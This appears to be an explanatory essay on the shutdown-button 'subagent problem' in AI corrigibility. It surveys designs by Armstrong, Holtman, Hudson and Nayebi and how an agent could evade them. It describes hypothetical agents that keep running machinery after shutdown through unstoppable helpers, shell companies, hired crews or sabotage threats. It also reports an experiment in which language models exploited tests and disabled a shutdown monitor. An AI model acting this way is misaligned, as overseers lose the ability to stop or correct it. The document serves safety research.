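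The agent's utility also depends on x. If x is 0, its utility is u, its ordinary goal. Otherwise, its utility is α/(1 + n), where α is a tiny positive number and n is the number of actions it takes. The agent therefore has almost nothing to gain unless the switch is broken, so it plans for that case and ignores the switch.

This works only if the agent doesn't calculate x. Finding out that x is not 0 would gain it at most α, while the calculation would use up resources that matter if x is 0. If those resources are worth 1 point of u, α has to be below about 10^−100 to keep the agent from checking. With a larger α, the agent would discover that x is not 0 and then do nothing. The programmers would notice this and could lower α and start again. One commenter pointed out that the agent could instead calculate f(0) and check whether it equals y, so f has to be slow to compute in both directions.

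An agent that comes to suspect that x is not 0 scores best by taking few actions. Armstrong objected that such an agent might build a subagent to protect it from interference and then "go to sleep". In response, the proposer made the reward in this case depend on how soon the agent terminates itself. Armstrong replied that the agent would never be completely certain that x is not 0, and could create a subagent that maximises u before terminating itself. It would earn the reward for terminating early if x is not 0, and benefit from the subagent's work if x is 0.

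The proposer then set u to zero whenever the agent has terminated itself. Suppose, for example, that the agent assigns x = 0 a probability of 1 in 1,000 and α is 0.02. Either the agent or a helper can earn 100 points of u by itself, and together they can earn 105. An agent that builds a helper and terminates itself one step later receives half of α if x is not 0.

| Plan | Score after the first repair | Score after the second repair |
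|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Build a helper and terminate itself | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| Build a helper and keep working | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Under the second repair, the agent keeps working but still builds the helper. The helper pursues only u and isn't connected to the off-switch, so pressing the switch shuts down only the original agent. Armstrong thought the repair might improve matters, but noted that creating subagents that maximise u "is still allowed, and doesn't directly hurt the agent". The proposer added this to the post's list of flaws, and later withdrew the post in a note at the top.

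The proposer also suspected that a helper could exploit Armstrong's method for changing smoothly from one reward function to another. The agent might build a helper that sabotages the new rewards only if the agent keeps following its old policy. The agent would never suffer the sabotage, but the threat would reduce the amount the method's correction subtracts. The proposer marked this argument as probably incorrect, but Holtman's simulated agent exploited his correction in much the same way, using a device instead of a helper.

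### Consistent but not stable

Armstrong concluded that the off-switch design, "like most indifference designs, is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable." He did not define these terms in the discussion, but a design is usually called reflectively consistent if an agent that has it and can rewrite itself sees no reason to remove it. To be reflectively stable, it must also be a design the agent would reproduce in the agents it makes.

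A utility-indifferent agent is reflectively consistent only if shutdown code doesn't lower its expected utility. If it does, the agent has a reason to delete its own shutdown code as well as to leave it out of the subagents it creates. A stable design has to make the agent prefer subagents that can be shut down, strongly enough to outweigh the utility lost by including the code.

### A goal that accepts updates

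*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) builds in such a preference. The transformation turns an ordinary goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates, which are changes of goal that people send through a designated channel. Shutdown counts as an update in which the new goal is to shut down immediately.

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that an agent with the original goal can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. Hudson gives the agent a free way to reject updates, so that every action comes in a rejecting and an accepting version. The new reward is

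Q(s, the rejecting version of a) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Q(s, the rejecting version of a) if it rejects them

where δ is a positive bonus. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, but Q includes its long-term prospects, so it still plans ahead.

Suppose people are about to order a shutdown. Finishing the job is worth 100, unplugging the off-switch costs 5, and δ is 1:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
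|---|---|---|
| Carry on and reject updates | 100 | 100 |
| Unplug the switch and reject updates | 95 | 95 |
| Unplug the switch and accept updates | 95 | 96 |
| Carry on and accept updates | 0 | 101 |

The agent with the original goal carries on and rejects the shutdown. The transformed agent does the same work and accepts it.

Like the correction f, this reward gives the agent what it would have expected without a shutdown. But f averages over cases in which no press occurs, while Hudson's agent supposes that it rejects whatever arrives. This agent gains nothing from an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, because rejecting the shutdown doesn't change the coin. As with indifference, the reward does not discourage the agent from blocking the channel if it can do so without losing anything. Hudson therefore wants disrupting the channel to leave the agent worse off.

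The transformation does not by itself solve the subagent problem. Until an update arrives, the agent does whatever best serves its original goal, which may include creating subagents that nobody can redirect. Hudson adds two things to deal with this.

One option is to let the agent also reject updates to all its "secondary agents", Hudson's term for its helpers, their helpers and all later descendants. When the agent evaluates the construction project, it then assumes that people never halt the digger, so the project is worth 100 instead of 85. The agent has no reason to guard the digger's button, and the chance that people will use the button no longer counts against building a stoppable digger, although the cost of the stop routine still does.

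The other addition is a penalty that outweighs this disadvantage. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives an incentive to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Before transforming the goal, Hudson subtracts a penalty δ_P from the value of every action in A_NRC, the set of actions that create agents without recursively corrigible goals. The penalty must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of Q.

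If project values run from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 is enough. The unstoppable software falls from 100 to −1, below a plan that achieves nothing, while the stoppable software stays at 99. The transformation does not cancel the penalty because the penalty is already part of the goal that it transforms, just as g_c is part of the normal reward in Holtman's design.

Hudson's Theorem 3.6 states that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible. The proof is that the transformed goal favours the same actions as the penalised goal, which never favours an action in the forbidden set A_NRC. Non-interference comes from a form of indifference, while provision comes from a separate penalty. Inheritance follows from the definition of A_NRC, which includes creating any helper that would have an incentive to create incorrigible agents. A helper with the same transformed goal is safe by the theorem.

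### What counts as creating an agent?

The theorem assumes that A_NRC is known. Hudson leaves a full definition of agent creation outside the paper's scope, and suggests that for now a designer could approximate the set as the actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This approximation would catch many newly trained successors, but it would miss the digger's control program if the parent wrote it as ordinary code. The action would then carry no penalty, and the parent would leave out the stop routine. The approximation would also miss an uncancellable contract with an outside firm.

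An action is either in the set or outside it, which fits training badly because training has uncertain results. Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of producing a helper that resists updates. If the designer puts such runs in the set, the agent will train no helpers this way, however useful they would be. If the designer leaves them out, the agent will accept the 1% risk for even the smallest gain. Hudson's design settles the reward after the agent chooses an action but before the action takes effect, so the agent cannot learn from the outcome through its reward, and the designer has to recognise the danger in advance.

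By Theorem 3.6, the agent also loses no performance while nobody requests an update, but only compared with an agent that has the penalised goal, not the original one. In the example, an agent with the original goal earns 100 from the unstoppable software, while the penalised and transformed agents both earn 99. If the project were impossible without an unstoppable helper, the penalised and transformed agents would both earn 0, which would still count as no loss under the theorem. The result also assumes that the rest of the world responds the same way whatever the agent's goal. Hudson expects any real difference to favour corrigible agents, since people would be more willing to cooperate with them.

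Hudson's experiments test how an agent responds to updates aimed at itself. In one, a simulated agent has to cross a tile that sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time. With the transformed goal, the agent accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two versions where the signal was active. Agents trained in four other ways did so in fewer than 10%. In another experiment, Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected this. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% when they were instructed to pursue the transformed goal. None of the experiments gives the agent a chance to create another agent, so only the proof supports the recursive version.

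### Corrigible progeny by definition

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that utility indifference does not ensure honesty or inheritance, and drops the correction term altogether. The proposed agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

1. Deference rewards the agent for waiting for a person's approval, and penalises it for acting without approval or switching itself off.
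2. Switch access penalises any change in the predicted chance that the off-switch will work.
3. Truthfulness rewards it for making only true statements.
4. Caution penalises actions that change how well a range of other objectives could be met.
5. Task utility rewards ordinary useful work.

The weights decrease down the list, with gaps large enough that no gain in task utility can make up for a loss of safety. Suppose deference has a weight of 10, the task has a weight of 1, and task utility lies between −1 and 1. An agent that acts without approval then loses 20 points and can gain at most 2 from the task. It will therefore sacrifice any amount of task utility to keep its overseers in control, which an indifferent agent would not do.

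Nayebi restates Desideratum 4 as "corrigible progeny" in a multi-round model that includes the agents that an agent creates. One of the agent's actions, spawn, starts a new process from given source code, network weights or a prompt. In all future rounds, every agent created this way must shut down on request, leave the switch alone and create only agents that do the same.

Nayebi assumes in the proof that new agents are corrigible, rather than deriving this from the five utilities, by defining the spawn action so that each new agent inherits its parent's five utilities. Theorem 3 limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step. Creating an incorrigible agent is not a separate item on that list. In a real system, the programmers would have to enforce the inheritance, and Nayebi suggests building in the five utilities and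 making sure that every new agent receives an exact copy.

The utilities could still help indirectly. An agent that waits for approval gives people a chance to read a helper's code and refuse. Caution may count against an unstoppable helper if one of the objectives it tracks depends on the helper halting. Switch access gives no such protection, because in the 2026 version of the paper Nayebi counts the switch as working if it turns off the agent while the rest of the world continues. That version also lets caution penalise any change to the agent's own utilities and weights, which discourages the agent from rewriting itself but does not cover separate machines.

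The inheritance rule applies only to agents that the parent makes with the spawn action. Nayebi's examples of other actions include "write". If the parent writes the digger's control program and a site worker starts it, the parent may never have used spawn. A simple control program also has no utility function to hold the five inherited values. It would need an ordinary stop routine, which is not part of the rule.

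Theorem 3 also applies only to very short-sighted agents. Let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts each later round, and let M be the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task utility. The theorem requires three safety margins, including the one for caution, to be larger than 2Mγ / (1 − γ). The margin for caution is always smaller than the weight on caution, which is the smallest of the four safety weights and therefore less than M/4. So γ / (1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which means γ must be below 1/9. A payoff three rounds away then counts for less than 1/700 of an immediate one, so the theorem does not cover an agent that builds helpers to gain a distant reward.

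### Can anyone check a helper in advance?

Exact copying also fails if an attacker overwrites the values that a helper has inherited. Nayebi therefore considers testing agents for corrigibility, but proves that no program can do this for every agent and environment. For any computer program P, one can build an agent that stays idle while P runs and does something forbidden if P finishes. A general test for incorrigible behaviour would then determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general.

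People can still certify particular helpers, such as a digger controller whose program is short enough to check completely. But the result makes it hard to construct Hudson's forbidden set when the parent can run any code. A designer who cannot sort every program correctly would have to forbid all uncertified helpers, including many harmless ones.

Nayebi proposes to check behaviour over a limited number of steps instead, and claims that a verifier can do this efficiently without seeing private data. The verifier must determine whether the chance of a violation within those steps is exactly zero, and trial runs alone cannot distinguish zero from a very small chance. The check also doesn't cover later steps, so a helper could pass a check of 1,000 steps and then build an unstoppable helper of its own on step 1,001.

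## Which helpers must be stoppable, and at what cost?

The designer has to decide what counts as a helper before anyone can check whether helpers are stoppable. The weights, vetoes and penalties that give a parent agent a reason to keep its helpers stoppable also depend on that definition. The designer must then settle how much normal utility the agent should give up to keep them stoppable. If the rule covers too little, some machinery will keep running after the shutdown button is pressed, and if it covers too much or is too strict, the agent may never build anything.

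### What counts as a helper?

Armstrong took up the problem of definition in September 2015, in a LessWrong post called *The subagent problem is really hard*. He thought that installing an off button was trivial and that designers could motivate an AI to let people push it. The hard part was that the AI could create subagents to carry out its task, and turning off the original would then achieve little. An AI can get around other restrictions in the same way. For example, if its computer cycles are limited, it can use them to build a second AI that has no limit.

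But he found it almost impossible to say what a subagent is. He asked whether the word covers a corporation, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, or a thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. A designer who looks only for a single suspicious program, or only for electronics, will therefore miss some possible subagents.

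Armstrong's best idea for detecting subagents was to look for reactive intelligences that can plan. A meteor heading for Earth should greatly affect the future, but a capable planner would divert it, and the future would turn out much as if there had been no meteor. So if random natural events that should have large effects turn out to have small ones, a subagent is probably counteracting them.

He saw at once that an AI could get around the definition by programming its subagents not to react in the way it describes. Suppose the construction agent has to make every reactive planner stoppable. It could write software that fixes each digger's movements for the next month and ignores floods, landslides and meteors. The software doesn't count as a subagent, so the agent can leave out the stop routine. An unresponsive digger is less useful when plans change, but the agent will accept that loss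 if it is smaller than the loss from including the routine.

Armstrong also described a subtler flaw in the test. In his example, an alien on an asteroid will take over the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. If there is no subagent, the alien takes over and diverts the meteors, so the test wrongly finds one. If there is a subagent that ignores meteors, the alien does nothing, the meteors strike as usual, and the test wrongly finds none.

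*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes a related idea. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If somebody reversed the steering on a digger that learns, it would learn to steer the other way, while a digger programmed with a month of fixed movements would drive into a wall. Only the digger that learns is an agent by this definition. The definition may be right about agency, but either digger can injure people after someone presses the shutdown button, so a rule about stop routines has to cover machines that are not agents.

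In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) tried to measure how much information a subagent processes. In his example, an AI wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. The AI will be asleep when a voice announces the right door, but it can program a robot to go in its place. A robot that chooses at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that uses the announcement always succeeds, so the difference in results shows how much information the robot processes.

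Armstrong then added a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to aim, and an unarmed one has to negotiate or deceive. He expected the measure to fail without some further idea. People also have more reason to want the robot with the bomb to be stoppable, but the measure would rate it as less of a subagent than the one that negotiates.

The alternative is to limit what subagents can do, whether or not anyone can define them. Methods for reducing an AI's impact count its actions through subagents as well as its direct actions. But the designer must then define influence, and that definition can have loopholes too. Armstrong considered a rule that the AI must have little influence once it has stopped. The AI would then have a reason to create powerful subagents that carefully reverse their earlier influence if the AI were destroyed.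 On the construction site, these might be machines that start up after someone presses the shutdown button and tear down the building.

### Engines, clubs and property

A designer could have U_S score the particular things that matter instead of relying on a general definition, but may leave something out. Holtman's U_S, for example, leaves out the petrol-engine plant, which could make 500 engines per step after the button is pressed without lowering the score.

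In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman suggests a penalty for any unstoppable subagent "originally created by the agent". He warns that the designer would have to define both "originally created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. Some loopholes are easy to find, such as buying an engine plant that is already running, paying the owner of another to expand it, or publishing a design and waiting for someone to build it.

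A broader definition would include things that people may not want the agent to stop. Holtman imagines a hobby club that the agent has founded and subsidises, where people meet for fun and build petrol engines for the agent's cars. After someone presses the shutdown button, the agent will probably end the subsidy. Holtman asks whether it also has the right to disband the club, and whether it must stop the members from starting another with their own money. If U_S deducted points for every engine that the agent's past actions had helped to produce, the agent would have a reason to do both.

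Holtman thinks property rights might be a good starting point for drawing boundaries. "Stop" could then mean minimising some basic physical quantities, such as motion and the speed of certain energy conversions, in the parts of the world that the agent owns. The agent would have to halt its own engine plant but could leave the club alone.

But ownership is easy to change. If a stop routine would lower the plant's value by 1 point, while selling the plant to a shell company and leasing it back would lower it by only half a point, the agent would sell. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover what the agent controls as well as what it owns, and the designer would again have to decide whether a corporation is a subagent.

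Minimising motion is also a poor definition of a safe halt because, as Soares and colleagues pointed out, it can endanger people nearby. A crane should lower its load before it stops, and a pump that keeps a tunnel dry should go on running. If U_S rewarded only stillness, the parent would have a reason to build cranes that freeze with a beam in the air. U_S therefore has to specify what each kind of helper may do after a press.

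Those permissions can create new loopholes. If helpers may keep working until the site is safe, the parent could write software that makes the site safe by finishing the building. Soares and colleagues expected similar trouble from any shutdown policy that requires the agent to dispose of dangerous materials.

### Hired people and agents that already existed

Desideratum 4 applies to subagents and successors that the parent agent constructs. Read literally, it doesn't cover a hired crew or an AI system that another company already runs, though either could do the same digging for the parent. Holtman's model does not assume that an agent will see any logical difference between a machine it controls with digital commands and a person it controls with messages. If stoppable diggers are worth 99 points and a crew is worth 99.5, a parent that only has to make its own machines stoppable will hire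 the crew.

The overseers may want a digger to stand still after a press, but for a hired contractor, "stoppable" can only mean that they stop doing the agent's work. The parent can prepare for this with a contract that ends on a press, payment in instalments, and equipment that it can recall. If the contractor then carries on independently, the case is like that of the club members who use their own money.

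These arrangements don't help if the parent AI has changed what a person wants, because that person may keep working for its goals after the payments end. A rule about hired people would therefore have to cover persuasion as well as contracts.

With agents that already existed, the designer also has to consider what they would have done anyway. Suppose a quarry would dig out 30 lorry-loads a day without the parent's order and digs out 100 with it. If U_S penalised the parent for all 100 after a press, the parent would have a reason to close a business that was running before it arrived. Penalising it for only the extra 70 is more reasonable, but the designer then has to estimate how much the quarry would have dug without the order. A digger that the parent built needs no such estimate, because it would not exist without the parent.

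### How much should the agent give up?

A commenter on Armstrong's 2016 post pointed out that people create subagents whenever they send others on errands. The commenter argued that any subagent may fail, so a restriction that allows no failures is bound to cause malfunctions. Soares and colleagues left open how much an agent should give up to preserve shutdown behaviour, but they rejected "at all costs" because the agent would then use up valuable resources repeatedly verifying that it could shut down if asked.

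Suppose the construction machinery will lower U_S by 1,000 points if it keeps running after the shutdown button is pressed. Without a stop routine, it will certainly keep running. Writing the routine lowers U_N by 1 point and leaves a 10% chance of failure. Each test of the routine lowers U_N by another point and makes failure ten times less likely. The designer has already made the agent care about what happens after a press, but must still choose how much weight the agent gives this relative to U_N.

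One option is a fixed exchange rate, where the agent will give up a set number of points of U_N for each point of U_S that it protects. The weight w in causal indifference determines such a rate. To score each option, the agent multiplies the expected damage after a press by the rate and subtracts the result from the value under U_N:

| Software | Chance of failure after a press | Value under U_N | Expected damage under U_S | Score at a rate of 0.001 | Score at a rate of 0.01 | Score at a rate of 1 |
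|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop routine | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 | 90.0 | −900 |
| Stop routine, untested | 10% | 99 | 100 | 98.9 | 98.0 | −1 |
| Tested once | 1% | 98 | 10 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 88 |
| Tested twice | 0.1% | 97 | 1 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96 |
| Tested three times | 0.01% | 96 | 0.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.9 |

At a rate of 0.001, the agent leaves out the stop routine. At 0.01 it writes the routine without testing it, and at 1 it tests the routine twice. At any of these rates, it stops testing when another test would lower its score.

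A fixed rate is weak because its effect depends on the scale of U_N, which the programmers do not trust. Suppose a mistake makes every value under U_N 1,000 times too large. At a rate of 1, the software with no stop routine scores 100,000 − 1,000 = 99,000, and the untested routine scores 99,000 − 100 = 98,900. The agent then leaves the routine out because of the kind of mistake the shutdown button is meant to correct.

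With a threshold, the designer caps the agent's expected damage at, say, 10 points, and the agent does whatever is best under U_N within that limit. In the example, it writes the routine, tests it once and gets 98 points. If the limit is strict, the mistake in the scale of U_N makes no difference. If the designer enforces the limit with a finite penalty, as Holtman does with g_c, a large enough mistake can outweigh the penalty.

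An agent that has met the threshold has no reason to do better. For example, it won't make a correction that would lose it a hundredth of a point but cut the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01%. An agent with a fixed rate of 0.01 would, because it values the reduction in expected damage at almost a tenth of a point.

The agent can also divide the damage among many helpers. If the limit of 10 points applies to each helper separately, the agent can replace the large machines with 100 small diggers that would each do 10 points of damage. None of them needs a stop routine, so after someone presses the shutdown button, all 100 keep running and do 1,000 points of damage. A limit on the total would prevent this, but the designer would have to say which helpers count, and the agent could still get around the limit by using a shell company that doesn't.

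Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that complying with a shutdown instruction should take absolute priority over the task. Their agent ranks its options by compliance and considers the task only to break ties. This means giving up the Archimedean property, which rules out infinitely large differences in value. If the agent could instead trade compliance against the task at any finite rate, a valuable enough task would justify evading the shutdown.

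Their rule works well when an agent either obeys the instruction or evades it, because the agent can choose whichever way of obeying is best for the task. But when the agent prepares its helpers before a press, it has to compare probabilities, which rarely tie. If it puts reducing expected damage above everything else, it will always prefer another test. Suppose it has the resources to write the routine and test it 99 times. It will run all 99 tests, even though the last only cuts the chance of failure from 10^−99 to 10^−100 and the project will then be worth nothing. If it is also free not to build the machinery, it won't build it, because that is the only option with zero expected damage.

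Nayebi uses a halting-problem argument to show that no general test can provide certainty about every possible helper. Nayebi lists three ways to proceed despite this result: restrict agents to a class that people can check, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict the class of agents, and adopts the other two approaches.

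Nayebi's own design can give caution the effect of absolute priority with finite weights because its task utility is bounded. But smaller safety losses require a larger weight on caution to outweigh any possible task gain. If task utility lies between −1 and 1, a loss of 0.001 requires a weight more than 2,000 times that on the task, and a loss of one millionth requires one more than 2 million times as large.

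A designer who wants absolute priority for helpers could create ties by rounding. If the agent treats a failure probability of one in a million or less as zero, it writes the routine, tests it five times and keeps 94 points. But this rounding is equivalent to a strict threshold, so the designer still has to choose the limit, and the agent can still build many helpers that each fall just within it.

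A stricter rule also gives the agent more to gain from helpers that fall outside the definition. With the 10-point threshold, complying lowers U_N by 2 points, so the agent would give up at most 2 points to use a helper that doesn't count. With absolute priority, the agent may have to abandon the project, so such a helper could be worth almost 100 points to it. Another commenter on the 2016 post suspected, as did Armstrong, that preventing a superintelligence from creating subagents would be much harder than designing controls that it has no incentive to subvert through them.

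Designers could reduce the loss by requiring fewer helpers to be stoppable. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. He also thinks that different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances, and concentrates on those in which an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He leaves the preservation of safety measures out of his discussion, but a designer could limit Desideratum 4 in a similar way and let the agent build garden sprinklers without stop routines. Before the agent built a helper, somebody would have to judge how much harm it could do. If the agent made that judgement using U_N, a mistake in U_N could exempt the diggers too.
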